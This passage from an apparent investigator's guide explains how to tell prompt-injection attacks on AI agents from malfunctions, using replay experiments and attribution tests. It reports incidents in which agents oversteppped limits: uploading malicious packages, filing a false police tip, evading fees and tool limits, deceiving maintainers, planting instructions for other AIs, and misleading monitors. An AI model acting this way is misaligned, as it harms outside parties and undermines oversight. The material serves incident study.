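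Later measurements show that the slowdown from making output repeatable depends heavily on the workload. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed repeatable output reduced the speed of the whole batch by 56 percent. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports losses of up to 74 percent and presents a method that reduces the loss by padding every batch to the same size while the model writes its answer. The method guarantees repeatable output only if the hardware and software stay the same. vLLM, another widely used serving program, still describes its repeatable mode as a beta feature in its documentation (*Batch Invariance*). An investigator should therefore assume that the original run did not use such a mode unless the provider confirms that it did.

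Turning the mode on afterwards doesn't recreate the original run either, because nobody knows which batch the request was in. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) also separates two sources of variation, sampling and numerical differences. Fixing the seed, the number that starts a random sequence, makes the sampling repeatable, but the serving software has to remove the numerical differences. If an investigator removes both sources, 1,000 re-runs will all give the same result. To measure how often the agent would do something else, the investigator has to let the sampling vary.

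The model and its surroundings may also have changed since the incident. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) notes that models offered over the internet change over time, whereas an investigator can keep an exact copy of an open-weight model. Websites change as well, so a re-run should give the agent the saved page instead of the live one. The programs around the model may use random numbers of their own, for example to create login tokens, and a saved copy of the agent's files may not include the state of the random number generator.

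### From a restored state to a comparison

A useful test compares rates instead of single runs:

1. Restore the context, files, memory and tool data to their state before the harmful step. Use an isolated copy in which payments and emails go nowhere.
2. Run the agent with nothing changed and measure how closely it matches the original trace. This is the *replay fidelity*.
3. Change one thing, for instance by removing the email.
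4. Run the changed and unchanged versions many times, with the same model and settings.
5. Compare how often the harmful action occurs.

The effect of a passage is then

effect = harmful rate with the passage − harmful rate without it

The test's result depends on where the company restarts the agent. If it restarts the agent after the agent has written that it will pay, removing the email will hardly change what the agent does. Restarting from a point before the agent read the email would leave more of its decisions open, but each run would take longer and the results would vary more.

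The investigator also has to decide what to put in place of the suspect text. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, describe four kinds of change:

- correcting errors in the agent's history
- attributing the same text to a different source
- replacing the history with harmless text of the same length
- inserting an error or a compaction summary that was not there before

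Replacing the suspected text with other text of the same length is a useful control because shortening the context may change what the agent does. Attributing the suspected text to someone else can test whether the agent responded to the supposed speaker. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite experiments by Kuan-Yen Chen and colleagues, who placed the same false claims either in the model's own reasoning or in messages from users, tools or memory. The rate at which models explicitly corrected the claims changed by 23 to 93 percentage points when the claims were moved.

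Changing the agent's context may not be enough if the agent has already changed something outside it. Suppose the agent had copied the new account number from the email into the supplier database. If the investigator removed only the email, the agent could still find the number in the database and pay that account. To measure the email's full effect, the investigator would have to restart the agent from a point before it changed the database, or remove the email and restore the old database entry.

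### Measuring replay fidelity

Runs restored from identical saved states can still differ. Pakhomov and Nijkamp demonstrated this in a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. They replaced the language model with a fixed script, so any difference had to come from the environment. They saved 24 states and restored five identical copies of each.

Copies of the same state always behaved alike, but they differed from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20 percent of the time. The snapshots had not recorded the live run's position in its sequence of random numbers, so every copy started at the beginning of the sequence and had different tool failures from the live run. When the researchers also restored that position, the copies matched the live run in all 24 states.

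An investigator who only compared the copies with one another would have missed the problem. The final grade would not have revealed it either, because the script retried failed calls and got the same grade each time. The experiment involved no model, so it does not show how much such differences would change an agent's decisions. But an agent that gets an error from a tool may well try something else.

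In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) replayed the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and web applications, without having a model make new decisions. When they reconstructed the original settings as closely as they could, 42 replays matched the original runs in printed output, database changes and test results. The number rose to 68 when they reset the random number generator before each step.

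Most of the mismatches were minor. In 25 of the 29 runs that failed to match at first, the printed text differed because login tokens included expiry times. Liu and Lu ran the rest of the recorded code for these 25 and found that 24 reached the same database changes and test results. A live agent might still have reacted to the different text.

A match can also hide an important difference. Liu and Lu restored one run in two ways, and both versions passed every check. They then added the same short program to each. In one version, logging out also cancelled an earlier login token, so a later attempt to create a playlist failed, while in the other the token still worked and the attempt succeeded. The checks missed this difference because the record of cancelled tokens was outside the database the researchers had compared. In a payment system, a similar gap could determine whether a transfer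 goes through.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a reporting standard under which anyone who claims that something in an agent's history caused its behaviour should test the claim by running the agent from a restored state, or use a method that such tests have validated. The report should include a *replay certificate*, a measured rate of agreement between restored runs and a reference run with nothing changed. If the argument depends on an exact repeat, the runs have to match step by step. If it depends on rates, the rates have to agree within a margin chosen in advance.

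This standard is sensible, but so far it is only a proposal in a workshop paper, and the paper states that its own measurements do not apply it. Exact repeats may also be impossible with a hosted model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to a model on an outside service, and none of the four pairs of responses they could compare matched. On a server they controlled, all 34 repeated calls matched.

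Comparing rates is difficult after a real incident because there is only one original run. The company can still check whether its unchanged re-runs sometimes end in the same payment and whether the steps before it resemble those in the trace. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) suggests reporting an *action-match rate*, which measures how often the replayed agent takes the recorded action. A low rate may mean that the reconstruction is missing something, but it could also mean that the agent's choices vary widely between runs.

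### What to change, and where

Shah's Causal Agent Replay is an open-source program for such tests. It offers five interventions, which would look like this in the payment example:

| Intervention | What changes | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | The agent makes the same decision again, with nothing altered | Find out whether it would still have decided to pay |
| Action | The investigator chooses the agent's action | Make the agent look up the supplier's old account first |
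| Observation | The investigator replaces a tool's result | Return the email without its hidden text |
| Context | The investigator edits the history | Put the telephone rule back |
| Policy | Another model takes over from that step | See whether a different model also pays |

Resampling helps find the step where the harm became likely. In Shah's example, a customer's message contains an injected instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The call that issued the refund only carried out a decision the agent had already made, though it may look like the cause.

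When an investigator resamples an early step, the agent also makes all the later decisions again, so even an irrelevant step can seem to matter. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which resampling still makes a measurable difference, which he calls the *point of commitment*. In the refund example, this is the decision to refund. The investigator can then examine the context the agent had at that point. However, a careless but genuine email could lead to the same point of commitment as a forged one.

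Shah tested the method on small artificial models in which he had planted the cause, so he could check the answers. The method found the correct step, but this is limited evidence that it would work on real incidents, which have far more possible causes. His demonstrations also used simulated tools, and he explicitly excludes tools with real side effects.

### Separating a correct diagnosis from a lucky second try

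If an agent avoids a mistake after an investigator changes something, it might have avoided the mistake on a second try without the change. Canale and Soulis designed ReplayRCA, a test of how well models diagnose failed runs, to separate the effect of a change from chance. The runs come from the simulated back office of an online shop, where agents issue refunds, cancel orders and answer customers.

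A model reads the record of a failed run and proposes one replacement action at one step. The software restores the state just before that step, carries out the new action, and lets the original agent continue five times. It then does the same with the agent's original action. Canale and Soulis call this second set of runs a *paired placebo*. The score is

causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

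In placebo re-runs, which restarted failed runs at random steps and repeated the agent's own action, the agent succeeded 27.7 percent of the time. Without a placebo, a worthless diagnosis could seem to work in more than a quarter of cases. Grok 4.7, the highest scorer among the 13 models tested, proposed changes that led to success in 55.8 percent of re-runs. Subtracting the placebo left an effect of 51.3 percentage points.

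In one failed run, the agent's email to a customer was missing or incomplete. Several models proposed a better email at step 43. With most of these emails, the agent succeeded in all five re-runs, compared with one in five when it sent its original email. Another model proposed changing the amount of a refund at step 42. The agent succeeded in none of the five re-runs with the new amount, but in three of five with the original amount. Someone who had only restarted the run at step 42 might have thought that the restart had fixed the problem.

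The company can use the same control when it tests the telephone rule, by adding an unrelated sentence of similar length to the compaction summary. If that also stopped most of the payments, the edit itself might be responsible, regardless of what the sentence said.

An effective repair may not address the original cause. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips a policy document at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. An investigator could repair the run by making the agent read the policy or by correcting the refund. In the payment example, adding a rule against paying new accounts would probably prevent the payment in every re-run. But the agent had never been given that rule, so its absence does not explain how this run went wrong.

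### The last-step shortcut in attribution tests

Researchers often test diagnosis tools without re-running the agent, by comparing a tool's answer with a label that marks the step where the run supposedly went wrong. Canale and Soulis cite a finding that, on existing tests of this kind, a tool that always named the last step would match the label 67 to 96 percent of the time.

In the original study, *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026), the range comes from three groups of customer-service runs in which the agents mostly gave up before finishing. The labels mark the point of giving up as the decisive step, and that point is usually at the end of the run. On three other groups of runs, the same rule was right only 12 to 41 percent of the time. It did little better than chance on failures where a replay had confirmed the decisive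 step.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) describes an even more extreme case, a test set in which no written reasoning follows the step with the planted error. Picking the last step with reasoning therefore finds the error 99.7 percent of the time.

An investigator should be cautious about a tool that is accurate on such tests, because it may have learned only where the labels usually are. In an incident, the last important step is often the harmful action itself, which the investigator already knows about. Naming the last step works less well when the test requires a successful repair. In ReplayRCA, GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell from 45.2 to 28.1 points when the researchers made it choose the final step.

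### The payment example in numbers

Suppose the company restores the agent to a point after compaction but before it decides to pay. It runs three versions 40 times each and counts payments to the new account without a telephone call:

| Version | Harmful payments | Rate | Approximate 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 14 of 40 | 35 percent | 22 to 50 percent |
| Without the email | 0 of 40 | 0 percent | Up to 7 percent |
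| With the telephone rule restored | 1 of 40 | 2.5 percent | 0.4 to 13 percent |

The true rate of harmful payments could still be above zero even though none occurred in 40 runs. If the rate were p, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)⁴⁰. This chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 7 percent, which gives the upper bound in the table.

The email's effect is 35 − 0 = 35 percentage points, and the effect of losing the rule is 35 − 2.5 = 32.5 points. Chance is a poor explanation for either effect. If restoring the rule made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 1 would occur only about three times in 10,000 such tests.

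The two effects add up to 67.5 points, although the harmful rate was only 35 percent. The total is too high because most of the harmful payments needed both the email and the missing rule, so the calculation counts them twice. Causal Agent Replay can divide an effect between joint causes with Shapley values, which average what each cause adds with and without the other. Assuming no harmful payments when the email is absent and the rule is present, the calculation is

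email: ½ × (2.5 + 35) = 18.75 points

missing rule: ½ × (0 + 32.5) = 16.25 points

These add up to the 35 points observed. In one of Shah's artificial examples, a failure required errors at two steps, and the method gave them almost equal shares of 0.44 and 0.45. The shares describe how the causes combined in the test, and the company should not treat them as shares of blame.

The results help the company choose between the three possible histories of the payment. In the pure attack, the agent would have paid the fraudster even with the telephone rule in its context. That now looks unlikely, since the agent paid without calling in only one of the 40 runs with the rule. The company should still read the trace of that run, because it might show a way around the rule that would work again.

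The other two histories, the malfunction and the mixed cause, remain possible. No number of re-runs can tell them apart, because the agent received the same words either way.

Removing the email also removes the account number, so the zero in the second row does not show whether the email's wording persuaded the agent to pay. It does make it unlikely that the agent regularly found the number elsewhere. To test the wording, the company could replace the email with a plain note that gives the same account number. If the agent still paid in about 35 percent of runs, the number alone was probably enough.

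The company can also test whether the email caused the loss of the rule. It can restart the agent repeatedly from a point before compaction, with and without any hidden text in the email, and count how often the summary leaves the rule out. If the summary omits the rule much more often with the hidden text, that would suggest the text caused the omission. An ordinary compaction failure would be more likely if the rate were the same either way.

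### How many runs are enough

Forty runs were enough because the agent paid in about a third of them. Rare actions are much harder to study. If an action occurs with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For an action that occurs once in 1,000 runs, this reaches 95 percent after about 3,000 runs:

n = log 0.05 / log 0.999 ≈ 2,995

| How often the action occurs | Runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it once |
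|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |

A malfunction can be too rare to show up when an investigator re-runs the agent. Suppose an agent pays the wrong account unprompted once in every 1,000 payments. An investigator who re-runs the payment 40 times has a 96 percent chance of seeing no error. The investigator would be wrong to conclude from this that the agent never makes the error by itself and that an attacker must have been involved.

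Seeing an action once is not enough to show what caused it. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the harmful rate from 5 to 10 percent, an investigator needs roughly 430 runs with the suspected cause and 430 without it. If an investigator tests 20 harmless passages, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm on each, an average of one will appear harmful. The investigator should therefore retest any passage that appears harmful, using new runs.

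Calculating the probability of the recorded action directly, as leave-one-out does, takes much less computation than re-running the agent until it repeats the action. But the agent might cause the same harm with different words or by a different route, which this calculation would miss.

### When the model suspects a test

An agent that suspects it is being tested may behave differently than it did in the original run. A reconstruction can contain signs of a test, such as a bank that answers instantly, a date that doesn't match the saved web pages, or a tool that returns an error whenever the agent tries something new. The agent might become more careful because it thinks someone is watching, or less careful because it thinks the money isn't real.

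Comparing two versions in the same reconstruction partly controls for the agent's suspicion that it is being tested, since both versions contain the same clues. The comparison fails if suspicion stops the agent from paying at all, because the payment rate is then zero in both versions. The investigator's change can also be a clue. A telephone rule added at the end of a summary may look planted, so it is better placed where the original summary would have included it.

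Investigators can make the reconstruction more realistic by using the original date, saved pages and plausible response times. They can also search the agent's reasoning for remarks about being tested and compare it with the original trace. Finding no such remarks is only weak evidence that the agent didn't suspect a test, since a model may not write down everything that affects its choice. If the agent never repeats the payment even with the email present, it could be because the agent suspects a test, the model has been updated, the restored state is incomplete or the action is rare. Until the company finds out which, the absence of payments in runs without the email is no evidence that the email mattered.

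## Looking for direct evidence of malfunction

Finding no injection is weak evidence of malfunction unless the search would probably have found one had it been there. Investigators often make the mistake of calling an event a malfunction just because they traced the text, re-ran the agent and found no injection.

A search of the logs would often fail to find an attack, because the attacker's text may be missing from the log or contain no instruction. A search can also skip records without anyone noticing. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained access to real outside systems. Anthropic reported in September that this search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

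Only 12.5 percent of organisations can consistently trace an agent's activity from the first instruction to the final output, according to a report by the security company Salt Security cited in *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026).

A company can measure how good its own search is. Someone plants 20 known injections and false tool results in a copy of the log, and a colleague who doesn't know where they are looks for them. If the colleague finds only 12, a clean result on the real log leaves plenty of room for an attack. The company therefore also needs evidence that points directly to a malfunction. Four kinds are useful, although an attack can imitate each of them:

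| Sign | Why it favours malfunction | How an attack could imitate it |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour recurs in runs that share no outside input | An attacker would have to reach each run separately | A poisoned memory note or altered system prompt reaches every run, and investigators may overlook it |
| The behaviour appears in controlled tests without an attacker | The agent can do it unprompted | The attacker exploited a weakness that the agent already had |
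| The action serves the assigned goal by forbidden means | An attacker usually wants something else | The injection presents the harmful step as necessary for the task |
| The behaviour begins when an instruction drops out of the context | The lost rule explains the timing | Hidden text made the summary leave the rule out |

### Repeated behaviour in the AISI tests

In the AISI tests of July 2026, agents had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Together with the number of affected Mythos 5 runs in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the figures break down as follows:

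| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The concentration in one model suggests that something about Mythos 5 mattered, although an injection that only Mythos 5 obeyed would produce the same pattern. The purpose of the actions is stronger evidence of malfunction. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, and AISI concludes that it did so to solve the challenge. The security writer Bruce Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026).

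The agent would have looked like a human criminal to the project's maintainers. It invented identities, researched the maintainers, and edited its earlier posts to look harmless when someone challenged it. But agents also conceal things unprompted, so such concealment doesn't by itself show that an intruder was involved. METR's catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and 25 of them involved both overreach and deception.

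The ten runs are weaker evidence than ten independent repetitions would be. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent. One agent also left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts and files. Later agents found and used these, so some of the runs did share outside input. An agent wrote that input, but a human attacker could have posted a similar message.

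The agent also planted instructions where it expected other AI systems to read them. If another company's agent had obeyed one, that company's investigators would have found a real prompt injection that no human had written.

### Forms, fees and a false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, covers less serious events. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around token or fee requirements for data, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of a web-fetching tool.

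In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the task of inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, filled in the police tip form and wrote that it had seen someone matching the description, although the page contained no description. The police treated the tip as spam and did not pass it on for investigation.

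An attack is unlikely to explain the false tip because nobody could have known that the agent would visit that page. The assignment explains the action well enough, since the page had a form and the model's job was to find something to do there. But the tip is a poor example of an agent breaking a rule. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit forms.

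Another case from the same disclosure fits better. Cross reports that an agent submitted a federal government form after being explicitly told not to. Outsiders cannot investigate these cases much further, because Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and some details to avoid exposing flaws in their systems. Only someone with the transcripts can check whether any of the pages contained text that encouraged the agents.

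### Goal drift under pressure

Controlled experiments can show whether agents abandon their goals when nobody is attacking them. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) introduced the trading simulation that Menon and colleagues later used. An agent manages a fictional fund and has one assigned goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Over 30 simulated quarters, it receives news articles and emails that favour a competing goal, such as profit, but none contains a direct instruction to change goals.

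The researchers compared each run with a baseline run that had no such messages:

drift = share invested according to the goal in the baseline run − the same share under pressure

The share is a fraction of the money available to invest. If it falls from 80 percent to 60 percent, the drift score is 0.2, and if it rises, the score is zero.

All four models drifted when the instructions simply stated the goal. Drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling the agent that the stated goal was its only one reduced drift considerably. Messages urging the agent to change course worked better when they appealed to helpfulness, for example by arguing that higher profits would help pension funds, than when they bluntly demanded the change.

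In a second experiment, the agents had to pursue profit for a while and then return to reducing emissions. Most of them drifted more when the temporary phase was longer. To test whether the instruction was too far back in the context, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with one meaningless message of the same length, and the agents drifted much less. When they instead replaced the agents' earlier replies and tool use with random text, drift increased with the number of such examples. Agents therefore seem to continue the pattern of their own past actions, although Arike and colleagues regard this result as only suggestive.

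Newer models resist the pressure much better, but past actions can still affect them. Menon and colleagues had agents pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the goal in the system prompt to low emissions. Two models, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning, consistently kept pursuing profit. But in a simulated emergency room, most models that took over from a drifting agent recovered, so the effect depends heavily on the setting.

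### Ordinary comments that override instructions

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) studied the same question in programming. A coding agent received 12 requests in random order, along with a standing instruction that favoured one value over another. In one setting, the agent had to write the passwords of test accounts directly into the code, which is convenient but insecure. In half the experiments, the code also contained comments arguing against the instruction. The researchers tested three models and ran each version ten times.

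The comments had a large effect when they appealed to security or privacy. GPT-5 mini was told to pass on user records without anonymising them. It always complied when there were no comments, but it almost always broke the instruction when there were comments about privacy. In a setting that put speed before security checks, its violations rose during the run and reached 100 percent by step 9. Appeals in the opposite direction mostly failed, although Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy. The models are no longer current, and the code was simpler than a real company's.

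These results make goal drift hard to separate from prompt injection. The mildest comments were friendly tips, such as a remark that most teams had stopped checking a login at every step. The strongest was a notice labeled mandatory that banned the required setting with immediate effect and included a threat to report violations. This notice reads like an injection, but Saebo and colleagues describe the response to all of these comments as drift.

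As with the supplier's email, whether such a comment is part of an attack depends on who wrote it and why. Saebo and colleagues warn that someone with permission to change the code could invent a security concern to stop an agent from following legitimate instructions.

The runs without comments are therefore better evidence of malfunction. In the password setting, GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 broke the instruction more and more often even without comments. A language model that checked the transcripts for deliberate violations did not confirm this, so the agents may have tried to follow the instruction and failed. That would still be a malfunction, though not necessarily goal drift.

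An investigator can remove the comments from a copy of the code and re-run the agent. If the violations continue at the same rate, the comments probably didn't cause them. If the violations stop, the investigator should look up who added the comments and when. Software projects usually record this information.

### Habits learned in training

If an agent learned to cheat in training, it should also cheat in tests that nobody has tampered with. Anthropic built such tests after its models broke into real systems. One was a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30 percent. No attacker was involved, so these models can overstep without one. The percentages are less useful for predicting behaviour outside tests, because in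 a replica of one incident the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

A test can show that a model has a tendency without showing its cause. Anthropic looked for the source of what it calls biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret evidence in ways that justify continuing, in its models and training data back to the Claude 4 series. It found examples in training runs, but they did not become more common as training went on, and it could not identify a single cause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes the incidents partly to such reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and partly to a failure of operational security. A malfunction can have several causes even when no attacker is involved.

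The link between cheating and other misconduct is clearer when researchers control the training. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an Anthropic experiment from November 2025 with a model trained on real coding environments. The model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do so. The experiment suggests that a model that has learned to cheat might have disabled a safety tool, even where an investigator would naturally suspect an intruder.

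A company that only uses an agent cannot inspect its training, but it can give the agent harmless tasks with the same kind of obstacle as in the incident, such as a test that is impossible to pass honestly, and count how often it cheats. A high rate makes a malfunction plausible, but an attacker may have relied on the same habit. For example, an attacker could use a prompt injection to tell the agent that a file it needs is behind a weak password, and an agent that tends to bypass obstacles would then guess the password.

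### Instructions that disappear or lose their force

The deletion of emails from Summer Yue's inbox is still the clearest documented case of an agent losing an instruction in compaction. The main evidence for a malfunction is the timing, because the agent began deleting emails only after her instruction to wait had disappeared from its context.

An instruction can also lose force while it is still in the context. Anthropic took the transcript of an incident in which Mythos 5 attacked outside systems, inserted a reminder that only the named targets were permitted, and let the model continue from there:

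| Position of the reminder | Runs in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| Immediately before the next action | 90 percent |
| One step earlier | 55 percent |
| Two steps earlier | 45 percent |
| Three steps earlier | 40 percent |
| No reminder | 0 percent |

Three steps of the model's own activity were enough to override the reminder in most runs. Agents in the trading simulation similarly continued their earlier pattern. An investigator who finds that the telephone rule was in the context at the time of a payment therefore cannot assume that it still had much effect. It helps to note how far back the rule was and what the agent had done since.

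Compaction can change a model's account of its situation as well as the rules. At many points in the same transcript, Anthropic asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Early on, the model acknowledged this in up to 88 percent of its answers. The share later fell to between 5 and 25 percent, dropped to almost zero after the first compaction and rose to about 40 percent after the second. Apparently, the first summary made the model's account of its situation worse and the second improved it.

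### Faults in the servers

Sometimes the fault is in the machines running the model, not in the model or its context. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that three such faults had intermittently worsened Claude's answers during August and early September. One sent some requests to servers configured for a different context length. At first it affected 0.8 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, but a routine change in how the company distributed requests raised this to 16 percent in the worst hour. Another occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong, so an answer to an English question could contain Thai or Chinese characters.

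The remaining fault was in a compiler, a program that translates code for particular hardware. The fault sometimes removed the most likely token from consideration, depending on which operations ran before or after, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

If such a fault changed a digit in an account number, nothing in the agent's context would explain the error. A re-run after the repair would go normally, and an investigator might wrongly conclude that an attacker had interfered. The useful evidence is outside the trace, since the provider may know of a fault at that time and other customers may have had strange results in the same hours. An intruder who had altered the server could cause similar errors, so the provider should also be able to name the software change that introduced the fault.

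### What the agent wrote while it acted

An agent's written reasoning often contains an explanation of what it did. In several hacking tests, Anthropic had told Claude that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but someone had left internet access open by mistake. The models kept describing the real internet as simulated, so in July 2026 Anthropic reported that they had attacked real systems thinking the systems were simulated. In September, Anthropic withdrew this interpretation and acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs from their statements alone.

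The change of view came mainly from the case of Mythos 5. The model had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public collection most Python programmers install software from, and 15 outside computers installed it. Researchers showed each tool result from the run, without the earlier context, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, only 1 percent of the model's actions were followed by reasoning in which it clearly made that judgment.

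The researchers then restarted the run shortly before the model committed to the upload and added evidence that the internet was real. The model mentioned that the target might be real in about 88 percent of runs, up from 11 percent, but it still went ahead with the upload in about 45 percent, as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the server was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by the original route. So even if the model sincerely believed it was in a simulation, that belief does not fully explain what it did.

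In another incident, the stated reasoning was more reliable. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, which suggested that authorisation mattered to its decision. Researchers confirmed this by re-running the incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, and the model went ahead much less often.

Reasoning written during a run can show which facts the agent mentioned, what it planned and in what order. If an agent writes that it found an instruction on a web page to send a file, that page is a good lead for the investigator. The absence of such a mention is weaker evidence, because a model can act on a passage without mentioning it. Reasoning can also mislead its readers. When Anthropic tested an automated monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor concluded that no real harm was occurring because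 the model repeatedly referred to a simulation. One precaution is to have a second reader examine only the actions and their results.

### Explanations given afterwards

An agent's later explanation of why it did something is weaker evidence than what it wrote at the time. A model has no memory of a run apart from the text in its context, so it has to work out an explanation largely by reading the trace, as an investigator would. If the context has been compacted, the model may not even have the original text.

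The wording of the question also affects the answer. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of its answers when Anthropic asked about it, and in 27 percent when the researchers described the answer as a private note that no operator would read. When the model admitted a risk and they asked why it was continuing, it switched to saying it was completely certain that everything was simulated in 56 percent of cases, and stopped or limited its actions in only 7 percent.

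Statements about what a model would do are no more reliable. An internal Anthropic research model that had also broken into outside systems was asked whether it would continue if it knew its target was real. In 225 of 300 cases it answered that it would not attack a real target, but in 210 of those it then carried on with the task, usually by arguing that the targets were simulated or by narrowing its scope.

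Researchers told the same model that it had treated signs of a simulation as decisive and explained away signs of reality, then asked whether this was biased. The model agreed at least partly every time. It was probably right, since other tests also found bias, but a model that had reasoned well might give the same answer to such a leading question. If an investigator asks an agent, "Did the email trick you?", the answer may be unreliable for a similar reason.

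Anthropic trusts a model's written reasoning and follow-up answers more than its other methods because researchers have more experience interpreting them, which is a fair reason to start there. But in the Mythos 5 case, the re-runs and the comparison with separate copies cast the most doubt on the model's account, so an investigator should test a model's explanation before relying on it.

### Reading the model's internal activity

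A developer can also examine the numbers that a model computes while it produces text. Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that translates those numbers into a paragraph of plain English. In the Mythos 5 transcript, the model explicitly called the environment simulated at 234 actions. At 44 of them (19 percent), the tool's description indicated that the environment was real, although the surrounding text expressed no doubt that it was simulated. A second tool, which compares the model's internal activity with the activity that normally precedes a given word, detected slightly more signs of words such as "perhaps" when the model called its environment simulated.

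These results fit the suspicion that the model's statements were more confident than its internal state, but Anthropic considers them inconclusive. The autoencoder can produce false details, and some of its descriptions also have a harmless explanation. For example, its description of the model as building a justification for continuing may only have been a summary of the text, since the model was writing an argument for continuing.

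For now, such tools are most useful for suggesting what to test next. They also require access to the model's internals, which a customer of a closed model does not have.

In the payment example, the agent would probably explain afterwards that it paid the new account because the supplier had changed its bank details. The company can give the same trace to a different model and ask it why the agent paid. If that model gives the same explanation, the agent's own answer adds little to what the trace already shows.

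The agent's reasoning before the payment could be more useful. If the agent wrote that the rule required a telephone call but the email said someone had already confirmed the change, the rule had survived compaction and the company should investigate the claim in the email. If the agent never mentioned the rule, compaction may have removed it, but the company would need to check the summary to find out.

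## Weighing the evidence and deciding what to do

The company in the payment example has several results, but together they don't settle whether this was an attack or a malfunction. The account number came from the supplier's email, the re-runs suggest that the lost telephone rule mattered, and nobody yet knows who wrote the email. The company has to combine these results and decide what to do before it is certain.

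### Attacks and faults in industrial plants

Operators of waterworks, power grids and factories have had to tell attacks from malfunctions for much longer than operators of AI agents have. They use industrial control systems, in which sensors send readings to controllers that open valves or start pumps. A false reading may come from a worn-out sensor or from an intruder who alters the signal.

Ahmed, Prakash and Zhou (2020), in *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS*, interviewed 19 researchers, security experts and plant engineers. Eighteen had no measure for telling attacks from faults, or had never come across a reasonably robust one. If a fault is mistaken for an attack, the alarm can needlessly shut a plant for hours. If operators mistake an attack for a fault, they may replace a sensor and leave the intruder in the network.

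An attack and a malfunction can look the same in the data. On a test version of a water network, a statistical detector could not distinguish a deliberate leak from a similar accidental one. Ahmed and colleagues suggest looking for differences in how the two arise. If a valve fails, the flow sensor behind it also shows a change, but a broken flow sensor does not affect the valve. An attacker who wants a false flow reading to look real therefore has to tamper with both.

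Without a method, people rely on habit. Chockalingam (2020), in *Distinguishing Attacks and Failures in Industrial Control Systems*, reports that operators of Dutch water infrastructure typically assume a technical failure. In July 2026, Hugging Face instead assumed that its intruder was an attacker. Each assumption implies an estimate of how common attacks are, and writing that estimate down is safer because others can then question it.

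### A probability model for floodgates

The most developed method for telling attacks from malfunctions is the attack-failure distinguisher. *Bayesian network model to distinguish between intentional attacks and accidental technical failures* (Chockalingam, Pieters and colleagues, 2021) applies it to a floodgate whose water-level sensor sends wrong readings. The gate delays cargo ships if it closes unnecessarily and can cause a flood if it opens at the wrong time.

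A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each variable. This one has three layers:

- Contributory factors were present before the problem. Five make an attack more likely, such as easy physical access to the sensor. The other three make a failure more likely: poor maintenance, missing shielding against electromagnetic interference, and an exposed location.
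- The problem is the wrong reading, and its cause is either an attack or a technical failure.
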